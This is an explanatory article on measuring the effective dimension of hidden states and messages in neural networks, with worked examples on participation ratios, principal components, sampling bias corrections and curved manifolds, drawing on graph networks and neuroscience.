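# The effective dimension of hidden states and messages in neural networks, and what it shows about what a network has learned

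## States, messages and what it means for them to be low-dimensional

An artificial neural network computes its output through intermediate numbers, each held by a unit and called that unit's activity. The list of all these activities at one moment is the network's hidden state, "hidden" because it is neither the input nor the output. Some networks have a dozen hidden units, while large language models have thousands at every position in a text. The units rarely vary independently. If two of them always rise and fall together, the second adds no information to the first, and a network with many such relationships has far fewer independent patterns of activity than units. The effective dimension of the hidden states estimates the number of independent patterns.

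Neuroscientists arrived at the same measurement by recording brains. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, point out that millions of neurons in the primary motor cortex interact to control just a few muscles, so their signals must be highly redundant. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, apply the same geometric tools to brains and artificial networks, because in both it is hard to see how a large population of units jointly encodes information. Artificial networks are easier to study in one respect, because a program can record every unit exactly.

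### A state as a point in a space

The state of a network with three units can be drawn as a point in a space with three perpendicular axes, one for each unit. The state (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) lies 0.2 along the first axis, 0.9 along the second and 0.4 along the third. Nobody can draw the 12 axes needed for a network with 12 units, but distances and angles are calculated in the same way. The number of axes is the ambient dimension. It describes all the states the network could conceivably have, so, as Jazayeri and Ostojic note, it reflects nothing about how the activity is organised.

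As the network runs, its state changes and the point moves along a path, which Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, call a trajectory through the state space. Many runs on many inputs produce a cloud of points. We first ask how much of the space the trajectory or cloud fills. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, a study of recordings from alert rats, illustrates this with the simulated activity of three neurons, where the points lie mostly on a tilted plane. Each point still needs three coordinates, but the dimension of the cloud is close to 2.

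States can be low-dimensional even when every unit is active. Suppose the state always has the form (*a*, 2*a*, −*a*). All three units vary, but the single number *a* determines their values, so the states lie on a slanted line. If only the first unit ever changed, the states would also lie on a line. The dimension is 1 in both cases, so we can't tell from the dimension alone how many units vary.

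### One step of a graph network

Many networks hold a single state at a time, but a graph network holds one for every node of a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some of the pairs. It also sends a vector of numbers, called a message, along each edge. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) described at least eight earlier models in this form and used it to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) explained how a graph network computes, using the example of rubber balls joined by springs.

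The equations here follow Li, Tolias and Pitkow (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Structure of Complex Systems Using Graph Neural Networks*. Time runs in steps, *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For the edge that runs from node *j* to node *i*, a message function *M* takes the states at the two ends and returns the message:

$$m_{ij}^t = M(s_i^t, s_j^t; e_{ij})$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is a short list of numbers that belongs to this edge alone. With balls and springs it would be the stiffness of the spring, and the message would be the force. Node *i* then adds up everything that arrives:

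$$m_i^t = \sum_j m_{ij}^t$$

This sum is the aggregated message, the net force on the ball. (Some networks take the largest value or a weighted mean instead.) A sum comes out the same in any order, so it makes no difference how anyone numbers the neighbours. Next, an update function *U* combines the old state, any external input $x_i^t$ and the aggregated message into a new state:

$$s_i^{t+1} = U(s_i^t, x_i^t, m_i^t; v_i)$$

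The numbers $v_i$ belong to the node, as a mass belongs to a ball. Finally a readout function *R* turns the state into an output:

$$o_i^t = R(s_i^t)$$

Li and colleagues read out each node separately with a linear function. Gilmer and colleagues, working on molecules, use a readout that takes the final states of all the nodes together and returns an answer for the whole molecule.

Every edge uses the same *M* and every node the same *U* and *R*. Battaglia and colleagues stress the practical benefit that one network can run on graphs of different sizes and shapes. The sharing also separates the general law of a type of system, held in the functions, from the facts about one particular system, held in the structural parameters $e_{ij}$ and $v_i$.

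A chain of three nodes, 1–2–3, gives a numerical example. Each state is a single number, the message is $e_{ij}(s_j - s_i)$, and the update adds the aggregated message to the old state, with no external input. The coefficient $e_{ij}$ is 0.5 in both directions between nodes 1 and 2, and 0.25 between nodes 2 and 3.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at the start | 0 | 2 | 6 |
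| Messages arriving | 1 from node 2 | −1 from node 1, 1 from node 3 | −1 from node 2 |
| Aggregated message | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| State after one step | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| State after two steps | 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.25 |

At node 2 the two messages cancel, so the aggregated message is zero even though neither message is zero. Messages and aggregated messages are therefore different sets of vectors, and their dimensions may differ. Influence travels only one edge per step, so the starting value at node 3 has no effect on node 1 until the second step.

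In a trained network, each of these numbers becomes a vector, and *M* and *U* are small neural networks learned in training. A run of 100 steps on the chain would yield 300 states and 400 messages (two edges, each in both directions). An analyst can pool all 300 states into one cloud of points or keep a separate cloud for each node. The choice affects the measured dimension, because the states of nodes with different $v_i$ may occupy different parts of the space.

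### Variance, principal components and manifolds

Beads fixed at even intervals along a bent wire hanging in a room can represent states. Three measurements give each bead's position: its distance from the west wall, its distance from the south wall and its height above the floor. Each measurement represents one unit.

The variance of the height is the average squared difference between a bead's height and the mean height. It is large if the wire climbs a long way and zero if the wire lies level. The covariance of two measurements shows whether they change together. It is the average, over all the beads, of a bead's deviation from the mean in one measurement multiplied by its deviation in the other. The covariance is positive if beads further east tend to hang higher, and negative if they tend to hang lower. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) describes covariance as a measure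 of how strongly two variables are linearly related, and treats a large magnitude as a sign of redundancy.

The walls of the room are an arbitrary choice of axes, though, so principal component analysis replaces them with directions computed from the beads' positions. The first principal component is the direction along which the beads spread out most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and each later component is chosen the same way, at right angles to all the earlier ones. If the wire is straight, the first component runs along it and accounts for all the variance, whatever the wire's angle to the walls. If the wire is bent into a flat arc, a second component accounts for some of the variance, and if it is twisted into a corkscrew, a third does too. A room has only three dimensions, but a wire in a 12-dimensional space can twist so that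 all 12 components account for some variance.

However a wire is bent, one number is enough to locate a bead on it: the bead's distance along the wire from one end. The wire is a manifold, a smooth set that looks like a straight line when seen from close enough (or like a flat sheet, if two numbers are needed to fix a position). Jazayeri and Ostojic use a ring as their example. A flat ring takes up two straight directions and a warped one takes up three or more, but a single angle locates any point on either. They call the number of variables needed to locate a point the intrinsic dimension, and the number of straight directions the embedding dimension. Principal component analysis finds only straight directions, so it can identify the space that contains the wire but not the wire itself. Chung and Abbott describe this limitation for curved surfaces of neural activity.

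Researchers differ over how freely to use the word "manifold". Chung and Abbott concede that real neural data are often not manifolds in the mathematician's sense, because noise and sparse sampling scatter the points instead of leaving a clean surface. Bayones and colleagues are stricter. They call whatever a linear method finds a "subspace", and call it a manifold only when its shape recurs across sessions, animals or halves of the data, it has a curvature or topology that linear projections miss, and it demonstrably constrains the activity. Li, Tolias and Pitkow use the term more loosely, for sets of vectors that lie close to a curve.

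### Dimensions that belong to parameters

Two other quantities in machine learning have almost the same names but concern parameter space, not state space. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mainly the strengths of the connections between units. Like a state, they form a vector, in a space with one axis per parameter. After training, the network stays at one point in parameter space, while its states still move through state space with every new input.

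*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced the "intrinsic dimension" of a training problem. Its toy example has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, and the only conditions are that the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which the parameters can move and still be a solution, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10. This calculation isn't possible for real networks, so the paper instead restricts training to a randomly chosen subspace of *d* dimensions through the network's random starting point, and raises *d* until training succeeds. A network with 199,210 parameters that classified handwritten digits reached 90% of its normal performance with *d* at about 750, or 0.4% of the parameters. Across 20 such networks, the parameter count varied 24-fold, but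 the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

This line of work has reached graph networks, where the risk of confusion is greatest. In *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks*, Shoaib and Li (2026) trained three graph networks of about 85,000 parameters each to predict properties of materials. To come within 10% of its full accuracy on formation energy, one network needed 15% of its parameter directions, and the other two needed roughly half or more. These percentages measure how much freedom training required, not how many dimensions the states at the atoms fill.

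The other quantity is an "effective dimension" built on Fisher information, which measures how much a model's predicted probabilities shift when someone nudges its parameters. Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, start from the question of how many parameters are truly active, in the sense that changing them changes the model. Their global version is

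$$d = \frac{2}{\log \kappa}\,\log \left\langle \sqrt{\det\left(I + \kappa F_\theta\right)} \right\rangle, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\gamma n}{2\pi\log n}$$

where $F_\theta$ is the normalised Fisher information matrix at parameter setting θ, *I* the identity matrix, *n* the number of data samples and γ a constant no greater than 1. The angle brackets stand for an average over the whole parameter space. As *n* grows without limit, the value approaches the largest rank of the Fisher matrix, a result that *The power of quantum neural networks* (2020) derives. A local version averages over a small ball around the trained parameters. Abbas and colleagues prove that it bounds the generalization error, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data, and in their experiments it rose when they trained networks on randomised labels. It is a measure of capacity, of how much a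 model could fit.

A more recent variant, the "effective Fisher dimension" in *Fisher Width* (2026), is even more similar to the measure for activity. It divides the sum of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues by the largest eigenvalue. The participation ratio, the usual effective dimension for activity, also summarizes a list of eigenvalues as one number, but its eigenvalues are the variances of states or messages along their principal components. The two measures can give completely different results. For example, a single unit with 1,000 incoming connections always has one-dimensional activity, even though its output may depend on all 1,000 parameters.

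### What a small number leaves open

In the graph network of Li, Tolias and Pitkow, each state consists of 12 numbers, but the effective dimension of the states is about 1.74. The participation ratio, which measures effective dimension, can be a fraction because it gives weak directions less weight than strong ones. What can we learn about the network from this low effective dimension?

A network's states may be low-dimensional because the network tracks one or two quantities and its states reflect them, or because its own dynamics hold the states to a narrow path. Bayones and colleagues name both as sources of low-dimensional structure in brains and add that they can operate together. Another possibility is that the inputs hardly varied, in which case almost any network, trained or not, would have produced low-dimensional states.

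Variance is also an imperfect guide to importance. In one experiment that Bayones and colleagues review, monkeys felt a vibration on a fingertip and had to remember its frequency for about three seconds. During the wait, the largest principal component of activity in the prefrontal cortex mostly reflected a change over time that was the same for every frequency. Keeping only that component would give a one-dimensional description of the activity that left out most of the memory.

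## Computing the effective dimension from principal components

A recording of a network's hidden states is a table with one row per state and one column per unit. To compute the effective dimension, we subtract each column's mean, find the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and combine them into the participation ratio. The same method applies to messages, with one row per message.

### From a table of activity to one number

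Two units and four recorded states are few enough to work through by hand.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, centred | Unit 2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| State B | 5 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| State C | 3 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| State D | 1 | 4 | −3 | −1 |
| Mean | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Centring moves the cloud of states so that its mean lies at the origin. The variance of unit 1 is then (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, and unit 2 has the same variance. The covariance is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. The covariance matrix holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere:

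$$C = \frac{1}{T}X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here *X* is the centred table and *T* the number of rows. (Some programs divide by *T* − 1, which rescales every entry by the same factor and makes no difference to the final result.)

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Multiplying *C* by the vector (1, 1) gives (8, 8), so its eigenvalue is 8. Multiplying *C* by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so the other eigenvalue is 2. These two directions are the principal components, and each eigenvalue equals the variance that its component captures (Wu and Pillow, 2025, *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*). The eigenvalues add up to 10, as do the variances of the two units, because rotating the axes redistributes the variance without changing the total.

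The participation ratio (PR) of the eigenvalues λ is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

and for this table it is (8 + 2)²/(64 + 4) = 100/68, or 1.47. A cloud on a straight line would score 1, and one equally wide in both directions would score 2. Omitting the centring would have lowered the result to 1.08, because the distance from the origin to the middle of the cloud would have counted as variation, and it is larger than the variation within the cloud.

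The spectrum (8, 1, 1) gives an effective dimension of 100/66, or 1.52, and (4, 4, 1, 1) gives 100/34, or 2.94. In both, two weak components hold a fifth of the variance. They add about half a dimension to the one strong component in the first spectrum and nearly a whole dimension to the two strong components in the second.

Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives its share of the variance, $p_i$, and the formula becomes

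$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Suppose we draw a component at random, with probability equal to its share, and then draw again from the full set in the same way. The sum in the denominator is the probability that both draws pick the same component. With five equal components, that probability is 1/5, so the participation ratio is 5.

Computing the participation ratio does not require finding the eigenvalues. Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of *C*, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all its entries. For the table above, the sum of squares is 25 + 25 + 9 + 9 = 68, as before. This form of the formula makes it easier to see that weak correlations can strongly affect a large network. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba, 2025) makes this point about the spread of covariances across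 pairs of neurons. Suppose 1,000 units each have a variance of 1. If they are uncorrelated, the participation ratio is 1,000. If the covariance between two units typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, each off-diagonal entry adds only about 0.001 to the denominator, but there are almost a million such entries. The denominator therefore roughly doubles, and the effective dimension falls to about 500.

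### What changes the number and what does not

The participation ratio lies between 1 and the ambient dimension *N*. It is at least 1 because the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are never negative, so the square of their sum equals the sum of their squares plus cross terms that are zero or positive. It equals 1 only when exactly one eigenvalue is nonzero. It is at most *N* because the square of a sum of *N* numbers is at most *N* times the sum of their squares (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and it equals *N* when all the eigenvalues are equal. If *m* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly *m*.

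Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, lists these among the properties to expect of any sensible measure of dimension, along with invariance to overall scale and to rotation. The formula has both invariances. Doubling every activity multiplies all the eigenvalues by four, and the factor of four cancels. Rotating the cloud changes the directions of the principal components but not the variances along them.

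Rescaling a single unit can change the effective dimension without changing the information the states carry. For example, two uncorrelated units with a variance of 1 each have an effective dimension of 2. Multiplying the first unit's activity by 10 raises its variance to 100, which lowers the effective dimension to 101²/10,001, or about 1.02.

Rescaling a unit's activity can change the effective dimension without changing what the network computes. A rectified linear unit outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes a positive input on unchanged, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs the same. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have effective dimensions of 2 and 1.02. Some analysts avoid this problem by dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation, but then a unit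 whose activity barely varies counts as much as one whose activity varies widely. Neither convention is right for every purpose, so a comparison between networks should at least use the same one throughout.

### How much of the variance the first component holds

An effective dimension near 1 suggests that one component dominates, and the formula limits by how much. Let *p* be the share of the largest component. Its square is one of the terms in the sum of squared shares, so $p^2 \le 1/\mathrm{PR}$. No share exceeds *p*, so the sum of squares is at most *p* times the sum of the shares, which is 1. Hence $1/\mathrm{PR} \le p$, and together

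$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} \le p \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}$$

The share reaches the lower limit when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. It approaches the upper limit when one component is much larger than the others and a great many tiny ones split the remaining variance.

Li, Tolias and Pitkow report an effective dimension of 1.74 for their 12-number states. In a single spectrum with that effective dimension, the first component's share of the variance, *p*, must be between 57% and 76%. The range narrows when we consider how the remaining variance can be distributed. Since the first component holds more than half the variance, the remainder adds most to the sum of squares if it lies along one other component, so $p^2 + (1-p)^2 \ge 1/1.74$ and *p* is at least 69%. The remainder adds least if all 11 other components share it equally, so $p^2 + (1-p)^2/11 \le 1/1.74$ and *p* is at most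 75%. Between a quarter and a third of the variance therefore lies outside the first component, which is too much to treat the states as a straight line.

### Thresholds, entropy and long tails

An older method counts the components needed to reach some fraction of the total variance, such as 90%. It is easy to explain, but the fraction is arbitrary and the count can change only by whole numbers. For the spectrum (8, 1, 1), the count is 1 at a threshold of 80%, 2 at 90% and 3 at 95%.

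Another alternative uses entropy, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over the components. The entropy-based effective rank is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Like the participation ratio, it equals *m* for *m* equal components and changes smoothly, but it gives more weight to weak components. The differences are clear in a third spectrum, where one component holds half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally.

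| Measure | (8, 1, 1) | (4, 4, 1, 1) | One half, then 1,000 equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero eigenvalues (the rank) | 3 | 4 | 1,001 |
| Components needed for 90% | 2 | 3 | 801 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 1.89 | 3.30 | 63.2 |
| Participation ratio | 1.52 | 2.94 | 4.00 |
| Total divided by largest eigenvalue | 1.25 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

The measures disagree by a factor of hundreds on the last spectrum, and none of them has made a mistake. All except the threshold count belong to one family,

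$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

in which a larger *q* gives the strong components more influence. Setting *q* to 0 gives the rank, letting it approach 1 gives the entropy version, setting it to 2 gives the participation ratio, and letting it grow without limit gives the total divided by the largest eigenvalue. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, note the link from the other side: the matrix-based entropies that some researchers use on language models include the logarithm of the participation ratio as a special case.

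Chun and colleagues also repeat a rule of thumb that a number of leading components equal to the participation ratio typically explains 70–80% of the variance. For (4, 4, 1, 1), rounding 2.94 up to three components gives 90%. For the long-tailed spectrum, four components explain just over 50%. The rule describes the spectra that researchers usually encounter, and printing the spectrum next to the effective dimension saves readers from having to guess how much variance those components explain.

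The choice of measure matters most when weak components carry information, as they did in the monkeys remembering a vibration. The participation ratio barely reflects such components. The entropy-based rank is more sensitive to them, but also to noise.

### Singular values give a different answer

Many programs skip the covariance matrix and compute the singular values of the centred table directly. Each singular value σ corresponds to an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, $\lambda = \sigma^2/T$, which is the variance along that component. Putting singular values into the participation formula without squaring them gives a result at least as large as the one from the eigenvalues, because squaring makes an uneven list more uneven. For example, singular values of (3, 1) give 16/10, or 1.6, while the corresponding eigenvalues are in the ratio 9 to 1 and give 100/82, or 1.22.

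Hadfield's "Patnaik-Pearson dimension" differs from the effective dimension used here. The formula looks identical and even uses the letter λ, but Hadfield applies it to the singular values of the centred data rather than the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. One of Hadfield's examples, a flat cloud of 1,000 points, has a Patnaik-Pearson dimension of 1.514. Converting its two singular values to eigenvalues gives an effective dimension of about 1.15. The two measures also differ in high dimensions. If the singular values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Patnaik-Pearson dimension is three quarters of the ambient dimension, while the effective dimension is five ninths of it.

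The derivation in Hadfield's paper supports the covariance version. It starts from a Gaussian cloud whose width along axis *k* is $\lambda_k$, and considers the squared distances between its points. Each axis contributes to those distances in proportion to $\lambda_k^2$. Applying Patnaik's approximation for weighted sums of this type to the weights $\lambda_k^2$ would give the participation ratio of the variances, but the paper applies it to the widths $\lambda_k$ instead. The resulting quantity can still be useful, since it runs from 1 to the ambient dimension, but its values are not comparable with participation ratios of covariance eigenvalues.

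*Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) uses both versions. It uses covariance eigenvalues for hidden activity and squared singular values for weight matrices, but switches to unsquared singular values for one matrix it analyses algebraically, because the formula is simpler. It also compares four measures of that matrix's dimension, and all four fall over the range of settings studied. A trend can therefore hold under different definitions even though the individual values change.

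### From vibrating atoms to recorded neurons

The word "participation" comes from physics, where the measure estimates how many atoms take part in a vibration. Each atom takes the place of a component, and the square of its amplitude takes the place of the eigenvalue, so a vibration that three atoms share equally scores 3, however many atoms the material contains. Physicists often divide the ratio by the number of atoms to get a fraction, and some use its inverse. In a perfect crystal, vibrations spread like plane waves. Bell and Dean (1970), in *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica*, computed the vibrations of a glass and found them less extended on the whole, and most localised at high frequencies and near the edges of the frequency bands. *A method for distinguishing between propagons, diffusions, and locons* describes the participation ratio as a way to tell localised vibrations, or "locons",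 from the more extended kinds.

Chun and colleagues cite studies in neuroscience and machine learning that use the ratio, the earliest from 2010. An influential later one, *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017), reviewed 20 experiments on macaques, rodents and insects, in which a few components often captured a large fraction of the variance. One data set needed 12 dimensions for 993 recorded units, and another needed 3 for 300.

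Gao and colleagues traced these low numbers to limits set by the task and by how quickly neural activity changes. When a monkey reaches for a target in about 600 milliseconds, the average activity of its neurons follows a trajectory that can't turn in a new direction until the pattern of activity has had time to change. If an appreciable change takes a time τ and the reach lasts a time *T*, the trajectory can explore a number of dimensions at most proportional to *T*/τ. A task with several targets adds the angle of the reach as a second variable, which has a similar limit. The product of these limits, which they call the neural task complexity, is an upper bound on the dimension. Once the number of recorded neurons is well above this bound, adding dimensions requires a richer task rather than more neurons.

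That ceiling is a real property of the activity during the task. A small sample imposes another ceiling that has nothing to do with the network or the task.

### Too few samples make the dimension look too small

Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane. Likewise, *P* centred states can't have a rank above *P* − 1, whatever space they come from. The participation ratio falls short long before it reaches this limit. Chun and colleagues derived an approximation for the value that the ordinary calculation, which they call naive, gives for a table of *P* inputs and *Q* units:

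$$\frac{1}{\text{naive}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{true}}$$

Strictly, the left side is an average over many random samples. "True" stands for the participation ratio with unlimited inputs and units. Chun and colleagues note that the three quantities combine like resistors in parallel, so the smallest has the most influence.

The *Q* term applies when the recorded units are themselves a sample, such as 100 neurons out of millions. It drops out for an artificial network recorded in full, if the question is only about that network and not a larger population. The inputs are nearly always a sample. If the true dimension is 50, then 100 inputs give an estimate of 1/(0.01 + 0.02), or about 33. Fifty inputs would give 25, and 1,000 would give about 48.

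The 1/*P* term arises because the calculation compares each state with itself. The inner product of two states is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and it is zero when they are perpendicular. For an unlimited supply of centred states, the participation ratio can be written as

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\text{mean squared length}\right)^2}{\text{mean squared inner product of two independent states}}$$

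In a cloud with many dimensions, two randomly chosen states are usually almost perpendicular, so the denominator is small and the ratio large. Suppose that every state has length 1. The numerator is then 1, and the denominator must be 1/true. With only *P* states, the ordinary calculation averages the squared inner product over all *P*² pairs, and in *P* of them a state meets itself and scores 1. These pairs are a fraction 1/*P* of the total. The denominator becomes

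$$\frac{1}{P} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{P}\right)\frac{1}{\text{true}}$$

For 100 inputs and a true dimension of 50, the estimated reciprocal of the dimension is 0.0298 instead of 0.02, so the estimated dimension is 33.6. The same bias can be described in terms of chance correlations between units. Among 1,000 independent units recorded on 1,000 inputs, these correlations are typically about 0.03 in size, which halves the effective dimension, as in the earlier example.

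The simple formula assumes that the states have about the same length, that the units respond about equally strongly overall, that the data are centred, and that *P*, *Q* and the true dimension are large. When the lengths differ, Chun and colleagues replace *P* with *P*ψ, where ψ is roughly the fraction of inputs that evoke a large response. If half of 100 inputs evoke almost no response, only the other 50 contribute much, and a true dimension of 50 is measured as 25.

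### A correction that leaves out repeated inputs

The remedy is to average only over pairs of different inputs. Centring complicates this slightly, because the mean being subtracted is computed from the same inputs. The full numerator and denominator therefore contain products involving up to four inputs. Chun and colleagues keep only the products in which all four inputs differ, so their method needs at least four inputs. If the units are a sample too, the method also leaves out products that use the same unit twice. The numerator and denominator are then each correct on average. Their ratio is still slightly off, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages, but this remaining error is usually far smaller than the one removed.

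Chun and colleagues first tested the correction on artificial data. They drew 50 random numbers for each input and 50 for each unit, then computed each activity as the inner product of the two lists plus noise, which made the true dimension 50. They varied the number of inputs with 100 units and, separately, the number of units with 200 inputs. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of both, with a small error when either number was very low. By the approximation above, the ordinary calculation would have given only about 29 with 200 inputs and 100 units.

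They also tested a language model, Meta's open model Llama 3, on 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English and Kazakh. For each sentence, they recorded the activities of all 4,096 units in each layer at the last token, which is the final word or fragment of a word. They then discarded sentences at random and recalculated the dimension of the last layer. The ordinary estimate depended heavily on how many sentences remained. Correcting only for repeated units did not help, as expected, since every unit had been recorded. Correcting only for repeated inputs worked as well as correcting for both. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the ordinary estimate was far too low in each layer but still showed the overall pattern across layers.

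This evidence is weaker than that from the artificial test, because nobody knows the true dimension of Llama 3's states. The corrected estimate from a small sample agrees with the one from the full sample, but both could be wrong. Together, the two tests make a good case for the method when inputs are independent.

In a network that runs over time, successive states along a trajectory resemble each other, so they are not independent samples. Pairing states from neighbouring time steps is almost like pairing a state with itself, so excluding only the self-pairs does not remove the bias. Ten thousand states from 100 runs may hold little more information about dimension than a few hundred independent states. An analyst can check for this bias by discarding whole runs, rather than single states, and seeing whether the estimate changes.

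Noise usually raises the estimate instead, because it adds variance in every direction. If 12 units carry a one-dimensional signal with a variance of 10, and each unit adds independent noise with a variance of 0.1, the effective dimension is 1.23 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues remove this effect by presenting each input twice and multiplying activities from one presentation by activities from the other, so that independent noise averages out. This does not remove slow drifts that affect both presentations. Most artificial networks produce identical activity when an input is repeated, so only networks designed with noise need this correction.

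Sampling bias also matters much less for low dimensions than for high ones. With states of equal length and 100 independent inputs, a true dimension of 1.74 would be estimated as 1.73. Correcting for sampled units in a network that has only 12 would do more harm, because the result would be the dimension of an imaginary larger population from which the 12 were drawn. If a small network is fully recorded over many independent runs, its effective dimension needs little correction for the sampling of either inputs or units.

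## Curved manifolds: effective dimension against intrinsic dimension

The effective dimension summarises variances along straight directions, so it can be far above or far below the number of variables that a network's states depend on. Both cases occur in shapes simple enough to work out by hand.

### One variable can fill many dimensions

Suppose a network tracks a compass heading θ, and two of its units have activities cos θ and sin θ. If all headings are equally common, each unit has a variance of 1/2 and their covariance is zero. The two eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are equal, so the effective dimension is 2. But the states lie on a circle, where the angle alone locates any point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

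Points spread evenly around a circle or throughout a disc have an effective dimension of 2, because the variances don't show whether the middle is empty. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* describes the participation ratio as approximating a manifold by an ellipsoid, and warns that it may greatly overestimate the dimension of a strongly curved manifold.

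The overestimate has no upper limit. Add units whose activities go through two, three or more cycles while the heading turns once. These are the harmonics of the original pair, and with all of them up to the *K*th at equal strength, the state is

$$s(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta, \dots, \cos K\theta, \sin K\theta)$$

Each of the 2*K* activities has a variance of 1/2. The product of any two averages to zero over a full turn, so none of them covary. The 2*K* eigenvalues are therefore equal and the effective dimension is 2*K*, even though the angle alone determines the whole state. With *K* = 6, a single variable spreads the variance evenly over all 12 dimensions of a 12-unit network. Equal amplitudes are an extreme case, and harmonics that weaken quickly add much less. If the *k*th harmonic has an amplitude of 1/*k*, even an infinite number of harmonics gives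 an effective dimension of only 5.

A long, narrow sheet produces the opposite error, an effective dimension lower than the intrinsic dimension. Suppose the states spread evenly over a flat rectangle 10 units long and 1 unit wide. An even spread over a length *L* has a variance of *L*²/12, so the eigenvalues are in the ratio 100 to 1 and the effective dimension is 101²/10,001, or 1.02. Locating a state still takes two numbers, and a later layer could use the position along the short side as easily as the position along the long side by giving it a larger weight.

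| Where the states lie | Intrinsic dimension | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, 10 by 1 | 2 | 1.02 |
| Rectangle, 3 by 2 | 2 | 1.74 |
| Ellipse, 3 by 2 | 1 | 1.74 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Filled disc | 2 | 2 |
| Circle with six equal harmonics | 1 | 12 |

Li, Tolias and Pitkow's figure of 1.74 for the states of their graph network would fit the 3-by-2 rectangle or the ellipse, whose points are (3 cos θ, 2 sin θ) with all angles equally common. Nobody could tell from that number alone whether the states follow one variable or two.

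### Common neural codes are strongly curved

Harmonics may look like a mathematician's trick, but a familiar kind of neural code produces them. Many neurons respond most strongly to one preferred value of some variable, such as a direction or a place, and progressively less to values further away. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, calculated the spectrum of a population of such neurons. All of them had the same bell-shaped response curve, and their preferred values were spaced evenly around a circle. The principal components are then harmonics of the angle, and the variance of the *p*th is proportional to

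$$e^{-4\pi^2\sigma^2p^2}$$

where σ is the width of the response curve as a fraction of the circle. Broad curves need only a few harmonics, whereas a narrow bump needs many. The number of components that hold 95% of the variance is about 0.44/σ. For σ = 0.01, that makes 44 components, and the same spectrum has an effective dimension of about 39. The neurons still encode a single angle.

The effective dimension grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is easiest to see when each neuron's response is a product of separate curves, one for each variable. Every eigenvalue of the population is then a product of one eigenvalue per variable. The sums in the participation ratio factorise, so (before centring) the effective dimensions multiply. Three dimensions per variable would become 3⁸, or 6,561, for eight variables. For broad bell-shaped responses to eight variables, De and Chaudhuri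 found that more than 600,000 components were needed to hold 95% of the variance. More data doesn't lower these numbers, because they come from the shape of the manifold and not from noise or sparse sampling.

These calculations are for idealised populations, but in real recordings principal component analysis often finds a few dominant components. De and Chaudhuri suggest that this may be because simple tasks restrict the activity, as in the ceiling that Gao and colleagues derived, and because some regions, such as the motor cortex, may not use narrow tuning. They also expect the overestimate to be modest for broadly tuned cells encoding a single variable.

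### What is encoded and how it is processed

The gap between the two dimensions may be informative. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects what a population encodes, and the embedding dimension reflects how the brain processes it. Their clearest example is a group of neurons in the mouse thalamus that track the animal's head direction. During foraging and REM sleep, the activity lay on a ring, and the position on the ring matched the head direction. The intrinsic dimension was therefore 1, but the ring was bent like a twisted elastic band, so its embedding dimension was much larger.

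The bending could matter if the next stage can only take a weighted sum of the activities. If the states form a flat circle, any such sum rises and falls once per turn, so it can respond most strongly to north but cannot respond to both north and south while ignoring east and west. That response needs the second harmonic, cos 2θ. Higher harmonics widen the range of functions that a weighted sum can compute, though they add no information about the heading.

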